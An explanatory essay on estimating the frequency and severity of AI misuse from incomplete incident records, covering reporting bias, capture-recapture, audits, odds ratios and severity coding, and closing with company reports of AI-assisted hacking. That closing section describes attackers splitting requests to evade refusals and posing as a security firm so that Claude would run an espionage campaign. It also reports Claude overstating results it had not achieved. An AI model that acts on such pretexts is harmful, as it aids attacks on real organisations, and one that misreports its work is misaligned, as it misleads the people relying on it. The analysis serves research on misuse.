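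Even the choice of phase depended on judgment. Under the six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counts as "endemic, mitigated". Abraham and colleagues called it "unmitigated" because they knew of no outside intervention that had reduced the risk in a lasting way. They conclude that their framework should structure expert judgment, not replace it. Their results clearly show that the statistics are not enough on their own, but one informal reading by the same team is weak evidence that experts can supply what is missing.

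### How missing cases create false risk factors

If every kind of case had the same reporting rate, an analyst would get the totals wrong but the proportions roughly right. At a rate of 10%, 300 frauds and 100 hacks would appear as about 30 and 10, still three to one. The proportions become wrong when the condition under study also affects whether a case gets recorded.

Openly stated intent is probably such a condition. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic argues that actors who are open about their malicious intent are often less sophisticated. A more sophisticated actor can present the same biological work as research on a vaccine or a cure. The person using the model may not even know the work's real purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive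 research.

One of Anthropic's cyber cases fits this argument. An Iranian actor was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the actor split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. A refused request can start an investigation, but refusing a request is different from detecting the actor. Anthropic caught this actor, so concealment doesn't always work, but nobody knows how much it helps because Anthropic cannot count the concealed actors it missed.

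A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that open and concealed actors are each responsible for 20 severe cases:

| | Real severe cases | Chance of detection | Cases in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open actors | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| Concealed actors | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| Share by open actors | 50% | | 91% |

An analyst who had only the record would find open intent in 10 of 11 severe cases and might call it the main warning sign. If a company then designed its filters around stated intent, it would catch even more of the open actors, and its next set of cases would seem to confirm the finding. There was also about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of detecting none of the 20 concealed cases, in which case every severe case on record would show open intent.

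Comparing severe cases with minor ones sometimes removes this distortion. Suppose there are also 1,000 minor cases by open actors and 1,000 by concealed ones, and each group is detected at the same rate as in the severe cases. The record would contain 500 open cases and 50 concealed ones, so open actors would again make up 91%. The analyst would correctly conclude that open intent is no more common in severe cases than in minor ones.

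The comparison fails if severity changes the chance of detection more for one group than for the other. Suppose concealed actors committed half of the severe cases and half of the minor ones. Investigators might work hard on severe cases but detect only 1 in 100 minor cases by concealed actors. The record would then contain 500 minor cases by open actors and 10 by concealed actors. Concealed actors would account for 9% of the recorded severe cases but only 2% of the recorded minor ones, so concealment would wrongly look like a cause of severe harm.

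Missing cases can also make a real risk look smaller than it is. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, in people who served in the military around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 among those who deployed to the Gulf and 0.38 among those who did not, a ratio of 1.5. The records had missed a larger share of the cases among those who deployed. When the researchers included an estimate of the missing cases, the rates rose to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio to about 1.7.

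### Finding a denominator

The most direct remedy for a misleading count is to divide it by the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues suggest first writing a question in a fixed form: among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm in this period? For voice fraud, an analyst might ask how many US adults lose money each year among those who receive a call with a cloned voice. Writing the question this way shows the analyst that they need the number of such calls, which nobody collects, though surveys may supply an estimate. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the researchers recommend giving no answer.

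Dividing the number of reports by the amount of use does not correct for the reporting rate. Aviation has good figures for the number of flights, and NASA has a well-established system for voluntary safety reports. Yet *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA itself warns that these reports cannot show how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. An analyst can still compare reports from one source over time if the reporting rate stays constant, but that is doubtful for AI misuse because press attention and companies' detection efforts keep changing.

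### Capture and recapture

Another method estimates the number of unseen cases from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. They use the share of marked fish in the second batch to estimate what share of all the fish they marked, and from that the total number of fish.

Suppose that one database contains n₁ cases, another contains n₂, and m cases appear in both. If N is the real total, then m/n₂ should be close to n₁/N, which gives

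N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If one database holds 200 frauds, the other holds 150, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000. Together the databases contain 320 different frauds, so about 680 are missing from both.

The method assumes that no cases enter or leave the population between the two counts and that the analyst can recognise the same case in both lists. It also assumes that being in one list does not change a case's chance of being in the other, and that no cases are easier to catch than others in both lists.

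The last two assumptions do not hold for public AI databases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that all three main databases draw on publicly available news. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the database's contents as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents. Most AIID reports come from a small group of contributors, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the most active were current or former AIID editors. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases, they could link some records because those records shared a news article or an AIID number.

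Suppose there are 10,000 frauds and journalists cover 1,000 of them. Two databases independently pick up 200 and 150 of the covered frauds, with 30 in common. The formula again gives 1,000, which is the correct number of frauds in the news but only a tenth of the real total. If the editors of both databases also favour the most popular stories, the overlap might rise to 100, and the estimate would fall to 300.

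Missed matches push the estimate in the other direction. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep records apart when it was unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a catalogue, but in capture and recapture each missed match makes the overlap too small. If the analyst recognised only 20 of the 30 shared frauds, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel the one from shared news sources.

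More lists help because they let an analyst model how some of them depend on each other. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate the number of unreported incidents and the deaths in them. But no list includes the incidents that every system missed, so the estimate depends on assumptions that an analyst cannot fully test with the lists.

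Combining sources that learn of cases in different ways, such as an AI company's logs and complaints to banks, would be better. Even these would not be independent, because if the company stops a fraud before anyone loses money, no victim will complain to a bank. That makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The method may be more promising for separate technical logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying it to incomplete logs of AI agents, though all of its data are synthetic.

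### Random audits of accounts

A company could measure its detection rate by choosing accounts at random and investigating each one thoroughly. Suppose it has 10 million accounts, audits 10,000 and finds 20 used for fraud. That suggests about 20,000 of its accounts are fraudulent. If its ordinary filters had already flagged 8 of the 20, its detection rate is about 40%.

The audit can also show whether detection depends on a risk factor. Of the 20 fraudsters, the filters might have caught 7 of the 12 who were open about their aims but only 1 of the 8 who concealed them. The detection rates would then be 58% and about 13%. The company could use these rates to correct the proportions in its records, but they would be very uncertain with so few cases.

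Severe misuse is usually too rare to measure with a simple random sample, so a company can sample some groups more heavily instead. It might audit one in ten accounts that ask about advanced virology, counting each case found as 10, and one in 10,000 of the other accounts, counting each case as 10,000. This works well only if most of the dangerous actors are in the first group, because a single case found in the second would add 10,000 to the estimate.

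Audits also work only if the auditors can recognise misuse. A scientist who sincerely believed that a weapons project was defensive might pass a careful review. If auditors miss the same concealed actors as the filters do, the audit will make detection look better than it is. Shared reseller accounts and unstored conversations would hamper auditors too. Still, private data may be the best option. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which concerns failures of automated systems, recommends getting audit data from the organisations that run them, as the most direct way to obtain denominators.

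### Bounding the answer

When nobody knows the reporting rates, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest values the true figure could take. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. In the example of open and concealed actors, the record contained 11 of 40 severe cases, and 10 of those 11 involved open actors. If all 29 missing cases involved concealed actors, the true share involving open actors would be 10 out of 40, or 25%. If all 29 involved open actors, it would be 39 out of 40, or 97.5%. The bounds contain the true figure of 50%, but they are too wide for an analyst to conclude much from them.

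Plausible limits on the detection rates narrow the range for the true share of open cases. Suppose that investigators detect between 40% and 80% of severe cases by open actors and between 2% and 20% of those by concealed actors. The 10 open cases on record would then represent between 12.5 and 25 real ones, and the single concealed case between 5 and 50. Open actors would account for between 20% and 83% of the real cases. This range is wide, but it excludes the 91% in the record.

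The record contains ten open cases for every concealed one, so open actors are the majority only if they are less than ten times as likely to be detected as concealed ones. An analyst who calls open intent the main risk factor should be able to defend that assumption. The bounds are only as accurate as the reporting rates chosen, and no reporting rate can account for misuse that safeguards on the strongest models prevented.

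A category with no recorded cases needs separate treatment, because dividing zero by any detection rate still gives zero. Suppose the record contains no severe cases by concealed actors. If the detection rate were 1 in 20, there would be a 5% chance of detecting none even if 58 such cases had occurred.

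## Comparing severe cases with minor ones

To tell whether something makes AI misuse more likely to be severe, an analyst needs to study minor cases as well as severe ones. Suppose attackers used an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, in 30 of 40 severe cases (75%). If attackers also used agents in 75% of minor cases, the severe cases show only that agents are popular. Studying more severe cases, or studying them in more depth, would not tell the analyst how often attackers use agents in minor ones.

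Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. They compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't, looking back at what each group was exposed to. The design suits rare outcomes because the researcher can include every rare case and only a sample of the common ones. For misuse, both groups should come from the same kind of record. If the severe cases came from threat reports and the minor ones from news stories, the severe cases would contain far more detail about the AI model, regardless of what caused the harm.

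### Writing the codebook first

A codebook is a set of written rules for turning a case report into labels. CSET, whose AI harm framework is the basis for several later scales, leaves users to specify their own rules in enough detail for a coder to apply them. Analysts should write these rules before coding, or they may stretch a definition once they know which cases turned out badly. Some revision on a trial batch is normal. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took categories from existing taxonomies, tried them on a first batch of incidents and adjusted them. Two members of the research team then coded the rest of the 1,331 incidents independently and settled their disagreements afterwards.

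Each factor needs three possible values: present, absent and unknown. Investigators usually learn more about severe cases, so marking a factor as absent whenever a report doesn't mention it can make the factor look linked to severity when it isn't. Suppose attackers used agents in half of severe cases and half of minor ones. If reports mention the agent in 90% of those severe cases but only 30% of those minor ones, the records will show agents in 45% of all severe cases and 15% of all minor ones.

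Coders should also rate severity separately from the factors, because someone who knows that a fraud cost $30 million may be quicker to call the fraudster skilled. One coder could see the facts about the actor and the method, with the losses removed, while another sees only the losses. The definition of severity must not include any of the factors. If an analyst measures severity by how harmful the published content was, deepfake tools will be associated with severe cases almost by definition.

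The codebook also has to define what counts as one case. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the millions of images together would rate 4 or 5. One solution is to combine related incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules require financial firms to do for technology incidents.

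### How the MIT tracker rates severity

MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies one set of rules to the whole AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents, which a language model classifies. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design. The model first summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms and classifies the risk. In a second request, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone. Mylius withheld the original reports at this stage because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short justification for each decision so that a person can trace mistakes.

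The original scale had ten categories of harm. Five are tangible: injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, and harm to people's rights, their privacy or democracy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists three additions: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels. For a survey of experts, MIT FutureTech published definitions of these levels that it adapted from work by CSET and Mylius. The tracker's wording may differ in places.

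| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
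| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

California's thresholds for catastrophe, 50 people dead or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage, fall in the middle of levels 3 and 4. A rating therefore can't tell an analyst whether a case crossed them, so it is worth recording the raw numbers of deaths and dollars too. (A loss of $50 billion has no level at all.)

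Mylius points out that the levels are also not equivalent across categories. A leak of two million people's data has the same rating as an attack with mass casualties. Users of the tracker's charts can select incidents by their highest rating in any category, which groups these two together. Averaging the levels is just as risky, because they only rank severity. Each of the first few steps on the financial loss scale is a hundredfold increase, so the average of a 1 and a 3 has no clear meaning in dollars.

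An unsuitable scale can hide the worst cases. Abraham and colleagues tried weighting self-driving car incidents by a severity field in their data. In that field, 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor and none severe, even though people had died in a Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber crash in 2018. The field came from an assessment of national security impact, and the researchers concluded it probably did not measure physical harm.

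### How far coders agree

In early spot-checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The scale then ran from 0 to 10. According to the AI Incident Tracker's June 2025 update, the project replaced it with a scale from 1 to 5 and reclassified every incident, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to today's ratings, and an error of one point now matters more.

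The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) later compared the model with people more carefully. Two experts independently rated the severity of 10 incidents in 10 harm categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several language models did at least as well against the ratings the experts settled on after discussion, so it is fair to call the tracker about as consistent as a human expert. However, the experts were not very consistent, and by design only two of the 10 incidents came from the malicious actors category.

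When severe cases are rare, two coders can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. Suppose each coder calls 10 of 100 cases severe, but they agree on only 4 of those. They give the same answer in 88 cases, 84 of which both call minor. They would be expected to agree on 82 cases by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33. This disagreement is serious for someone studying severe cases, because the coders disagree on 12 of the 16 cases that either called severe.

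Other recent studies had better agreement, but mostly on easier questions:

| Study | What the coders judged | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | Two experts | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Category of harm | Two researchers | Alpha 0.73 |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Main failure behind the incident | Two researchers | Alpha 0.67 |
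| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Flag for worst-case harm the reports could not confirm | Two researchers | Kappa 0.58 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Kind of risk | Two language models | Kappa 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Who deployed the system | Two language models | Kappa 0.66 to 0.84 |

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as kappa. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. The child-safety team measured agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents before settling any disputes, and it describes as provisional every finding that depends on the main failure. Agreement was lowest on contested boundaries, including the one between improper and malicious use, which determines whether a case belongs in a study of misuse.

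The high figures from Allmendinger and colleagues also need some care because both of their coders were Claude models, which might make the same mistakes, though the stronger model also agreed closely with a human. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used models from three different developers to classify 6,639 incidents, nearly all of them software security advisories, and treated agreement among the three as a sign of confidence. An analyst of misuse could similarly repeat a comparison using only the cases on which every coder agreed, to check whether a risk factor depends on the doubtful cases.

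Agreement with human coders is a limited test of a language model's accuracy, because neither can recover facts that a record leaves out. In a blind check of 300 records for *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a language model agreed with each of two annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, but all three had read the same text. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), based on more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable.

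### Calculating an odds ratio

Once the coding is done, the comparison itself is simple. Suppose "severe" means a loss of at least $1 million, and the analyst has 40 severe cases and 160 minor ones:

| | Severe | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker used an agent | 30 | 60 |
| Attacker did not | 10 | 100 |

Among severe cases, the odds that the attacker used an agent are 30 to 10, or 3. Among minor cases they are 60 to 100, or 0.6. The odds ratio is

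(30 / 10) / (60 / 100) = 3 / 0.6 = 5

A ratio of 1 would mean that agents were equally common in both groups. With so few cases, an estimate of 5 is rough. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/30 + 1/10 + 1/60 + 1/100) = 0.4, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3 to 11.

The interval accounts for chance but not for unequal reporting. Suppose databases record severe cases without an AI agent only half as often as severe cases with one, perhaps because cases with an agent are more newsworthy, and that reporting of minor cases doesn't depend on agents. The 30 recorded severe cases with an agent and 10 without would then reflect true odds of 30 to 20, or 1.5, and the true odds ratio would be 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5. Unequal reporting would explain the whole association only if databases recorded severe cases with an agent five times as often as those without.

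Errors in the severity ratings usually make a real association look weaker. Suppose the table shows the correct ratings for its 200 cases, but a careless coder rates 10% of the minor cases as severe. That moves 6 cases with an agent and 10 without one into the severe column. There are then 36 severe and 54 minor cases with an agent, and 20 severe and 90 minor cases without one, so the odds ratio falls from 5 to 3. Because minor cases usually outnumber severe ones, even a low error rate among them can add many wrongly rated cases to the severe group.

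The table also can't show how likely an attack with an agent is to be severe. Of the 90 cases with an agent, 30 were severe, but that share depends on the analyst's choice to include 160 minor cases. If the analyst had included 1,600 minor cases, with the same proportion involving an agent, the severe share would be 30 out of 630, or about 5%, and the odds ratio would still be 5.

To get a probability, the analyst needs to know from another source how common severe cases are. If 1 in 1,000 cases of misuse were severe, the same odds ratio would imply a severe outcome in about 1 in 500 cases with an agent and 1 in 2,500 without. These would still be probabilities per case of misuse, and of losses above $1 million rather than of a catastrophe.

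### When something else explains the difference

Agents might go with severe harm without causing any of it. Skilled attackers may be more likely to choose agents and also more likely to cause large losses with whatever tools they have. Skill would then be a confounder, a condition that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The same 200 cases could break down like this:

| | Severe | Minor | Share severe |
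|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker, agent | 27 | 18 | 60% |
| Skilled attacker, no agent | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Less skilled attacker, agent | 3 | 42 | 7% |
| Less skilled attacker, no agent | 7 | 98 | 7% |

The two groups add up to the earlier table, which has an odds ratio of 5, but the odds ratio within each group is 1. If skill were the only confounder, taking agents away from these attackers would have prevented none of the severe cases.

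Only strong confounding could produce a ratio of 5 when there is no real effect. In this example, skilled attackers account for 75% of the severe cases but only 12.5% of the minor ones, and they use agents three times as often as other attackers. An analyst who has no data on skill can still ask whether differences that large are believable. If they aren't, confounding might explain part of the association but not all of it.

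Adjusting for skill by comparing only attackers with similar skill labels can remove the effect that the analyst wants to measure. This happens if an agent enables a novice to work like an expert and the coder labels that novice "skilled". The codebook should therefore define skill as what the attacker could do before using AI, and forbid coders to infer it from the size of the loss.

These problems help explain why *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes no causal claims. It counts how often a type of harm and a type of failure occur in the same incident, and calls the result a documented association. The researchers say they avoid causal claims because the reports are observational and vary in detail. They did not fit statistical models or test hypotheses. They also warn that the incidents are not independent, because a single product can generate many of them. The same applies to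 misuse. If one gang committed 20 of the 30 severe frauds involving agents, an analyst would learn much more from those frauds about the gang than about agents.

### Several causes and few severe cases

Many studies assign each incident one primary cause, which keeps the counts simple but hides how causes combine. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn photographs of clothed classmates into fake nude images. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* codes the primary failure as malicious use. It mentions that the app did not restrict depictions of identifiable minors, but leaves this out of the count. Assigning one cause would be an even bigger problem in a study of misuse, where every case involves a person who intended harm or broke the law. Coders could name that person's conduct as the primary cause every time and never count a missing safeguard.

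The rule also affects the study's policy advice. Of 447 incidents involving the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, 100 have malicious use as their primary failure, and the researchers infer that controls on misuse alone would miss most of the others. That may be right, but some of the 78 incidents coded as failures of governance could also have involved malicious use, and controls on misuse might have stopped those. Coding each factor separately as present, absent or unknown would avoid this problem.

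However, an analyst who codes more factors needs more severe cases. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated factors at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will look significant by luck. A common rule of thumb in regression is to have about ten severe cases for each factor, so 40 cases would support about four factors. Combinations of factors are even harder to test, because six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, which is more than the number of severe cases.

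When there are very few severe cases, even one factor's association with severity can't be estimated reliably. If the attacker used an agent in 3 of 4 severe cases, the odds ratio against the same 160 minor cases would again be 5. But its confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 49, so the data would be compatible with agents making severe harm less likely. An analyst should choose a few factors in advance, each with a mechanism by which it could affect severity, and treat any other findings as ideas to test on new cases.

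### Taking one case apart with a fault tree

When there are too few severe cases to compare, an analyst can study how the causes combined in one of them. Safety engineers do this with fault trees. The analyst puts the harm at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what had to happen. An AND gate joins conditions that were all necessary, and an OR gate joins conditions where any one would have been enough.

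Here is a small tree for an invented case, in which a father sends $13,000 to a scammer who claims to be holding his daughter:

- The father sends the money (AND: all three conditions below)
  - He believes the caller has his daughter (OR: either is enough)
    - The caller plays a clone of her voice
    - An accomplice imitates her
  - He cannot reach her to check
  - The payment goes through (AND: both)
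    - He pays by a method that nobody can reverse
    - His bank does not stop the transfer

The tree separates preconditions from conditions that only make the harm more likely. The father would have kept his money if he had reached his daughter or the bank had stopped the transfer, so both failures are preconditions. The voice clone only made the harm more likely, because an accomplice might have fooled him without AI. But if a clone convinces 40% of parents and an accomplice only 5%, a scammer is eight times as likely to succeed at this step with a clone.

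A comparison of many cases would miss the bank's role if the transfer went through in all of them. But one tree can't show that a condition is more common in severe cases than in minor ones, and it includes only the causes the analyst thought of. Trees of several severe cases can suggest which conditions to code, and a comparison with minor cases can then test whether those conditions are more common in severe ones.

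Mylius showed in 2024 how language models could suggest causes for fault trees from incident reports, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026). MIT's tracker has since added a fishbone diagram of possible causes, generated by a model, for each incident. Fishbone diagrams group causes by type but have no AND or OR gates, so they don't show whether two causes were both necessary or either would have been enough.

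These causes are only suggestions, because most reports do not contain enough evidence to confirm them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is good enough for spotting trends. Building a reliable fault tree takes activity logs and details of the system. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have had companies give authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root causes, which is close to the information a fault tree requires.

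### Which kinds of misuse receive high severity ratings

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's undated *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 35% of all incidents in its tracker, and 57% of incidents from 2025, to malicious actors. Of 426 such incidents, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These figures show how often each kind of misuse appears in the database, not how much harm it did.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* comes closest to a finding on severity. It covers incidents that caused moderate or severe harm of several types at once, and malicious actors' share of these incidents increased significantly over five years. But their share of all incidents also increased, so misuse may have become more common in the records without becoming more severe relative to other incidents. For example, if malicious actors' share rose from 30% to 57% among both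 severe and minor incidents, the odds ratio between the two groups would stay at 1. MIT's written findings don't include the figures needed to rule this out, or a breakdown of severity by kind of misuse. An analyst could start with the tracker's interactive charts, which can filter malicious-actor incidents by severity.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the ratings in a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, 567 of them by malicious actors. It compares types of harm across all the incidents, not kinds of misuse. On a measure of how far ratings for direct harm lean towards the top of the scale, toxic or malicious content ranked first, at 0.36, and environmental damage last, at 0.25. This fits with MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, which reports that fewer incidents each year have a negligible rating for malicious content.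 It suggests that deepfakes and similar misuse often receive more than the lowest rating, but accidents and malfunctions can produce harmful content too.

In the same paper, Giudici and colleagues also calculated how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels for each category of harm. Environmental damage had the highest value, probably because nearly all of its ratings are the same. MIT reports only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. The researchers warn that a high value does not mean greater severity.

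The financial ratings need checking before anyone uses them to find severe misuse. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 are rated 1 for direct financial harm, a level that includes incidents with no financial harm, and ten are rated 5. If level 5 means what it did in the expert survey, each of those ten caused a direct loss of at least $100 billion. That is hard to believe, because cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for all of 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. Either the tracker defines the level differently or the model made mistakes, so an analyst should read all ten cases before treating them as the worst on record.

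Fraud is the only kind of misuse with enough cases in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* for a detailed comparison. The tracker reports that few malicious-actor incidents in the last three years were cyberattacks, so comparing severe AI-assisted hacking with minor cases will require other records.

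## What the cyberattack cases show

Hacking is the best-documented kind of AI misuse. AI companies and security firms have published detailed accounts of it since 2024, and security experts already had a standard way to divide an attack into stages. Analysts can therefore examine which stage AI helped with, which is rarely possible for a fraud reported only in a news story.

### Finding the bottleneck in an attack

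*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Google DeepMind for using records of AI misuse to find what could lead to catastrophic harm. The researchers began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. In many of them, attackers wanted help with mundane tasks, such as understanding publicly known software flaws, inventing company profiles or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive.

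The researchers combined these attempts with Google's files on past breaches to choose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They favoured attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. Because of that last criterion, the list can't show what proportion of serious attacks AI would help with.

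They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost an attacker most. They read accounts of past breaches and asked ten of Google's hacking experts about 13 notorious attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

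| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious code or message | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
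| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% |

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could make the expensive stages cheap. If AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90% in an attack with these average shares, the whole attack would become about 32% cheaper. Reconnaissance's share of the cost would rise from 19% to 28%, making it the most expensive stage, so the analysis needs to be repeated as AI improves.

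The last part of the method is to test AI models on the bottlenecks. The researchers chose 50 hacking challenges that required the relevant skills, and the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11. That score is now out of date, but their criticism of other tests is less so. Those tests concentrated on breaking in and neglected skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, so a company relying on them could have missed much of the help AI can give an attacker.

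The cost estimates are rough. One or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and when one expert worked alone, a second commented on the results. Leaving out SolarWinds reduces the average share for actions on objectives from 18% to 11%. A more important limitation for finding risk factors is that the researchers picked all 13 attacks for their exceptionally high impact. Without minor attacks for comparison, the method can show where AI would save an attacker the most work but not what made these attacks severe.

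### How the companies' findings changed

In October 2025, OpenAI reported no evidence of new tactics in the hacking it had disrupted, and no sign that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. One Chinese-speaking group, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, used ChatGPT mainly to write phishing emails and fix its tools. OpenAI described the gain as "incremental efficiency". Its models refused openly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify what these people did outside its service, so its finding is mainly about what they got from the model rather than what they achieved with it.

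Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published a month later, described a very different case. A group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. They told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests.

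Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They mostly used ordinary, freely available security tools.

The two reports describe different attackers using different products, so they don't show that AI hacking changed dramatically in a month. The spies used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands itself, while OpenAI found that the malware developer in its report had not used its models to run any of the tools. Anthropic had also detected the spies' campaign in mid-September 2025, before OpenAI published its report.

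Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first, which would make this a near miss. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password.

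The evidence that AI helped is indirect. Google did not have any conversations between the attackers and an AI model, and it does not believe they used its own Gemini model. It inferred AI use from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google has high confidence in this conclusion, but the style is better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that AI discovered the flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, so one case is a small part of the total.

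By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that methods like those of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Most operations in its report relied on AI to carry out or coordinate the attack. Attackers still got in through familiar means, such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Anthropic argued that the economics had changed because attackers could delegate to AI work that used to require a team.

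Two months later, Google announced another first. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Mancini (2026), in The Hill story *Google*, reports that Google's new threat level still involves at least one human operator. A year earlier, Anthropic had similarly described an espionage campaign as the first cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale. Calling an attack the "first autonomous attack" therefore means little without a list of the decisions that people still made.

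*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 cases from published reports and classifies how much of each attack AI carried out. By its count, AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to mid-November (45%). This trend agrees with the companies' own accounts but isn't independent of them, because the list consists of published reports. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers.

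### Spies and data thieves compared

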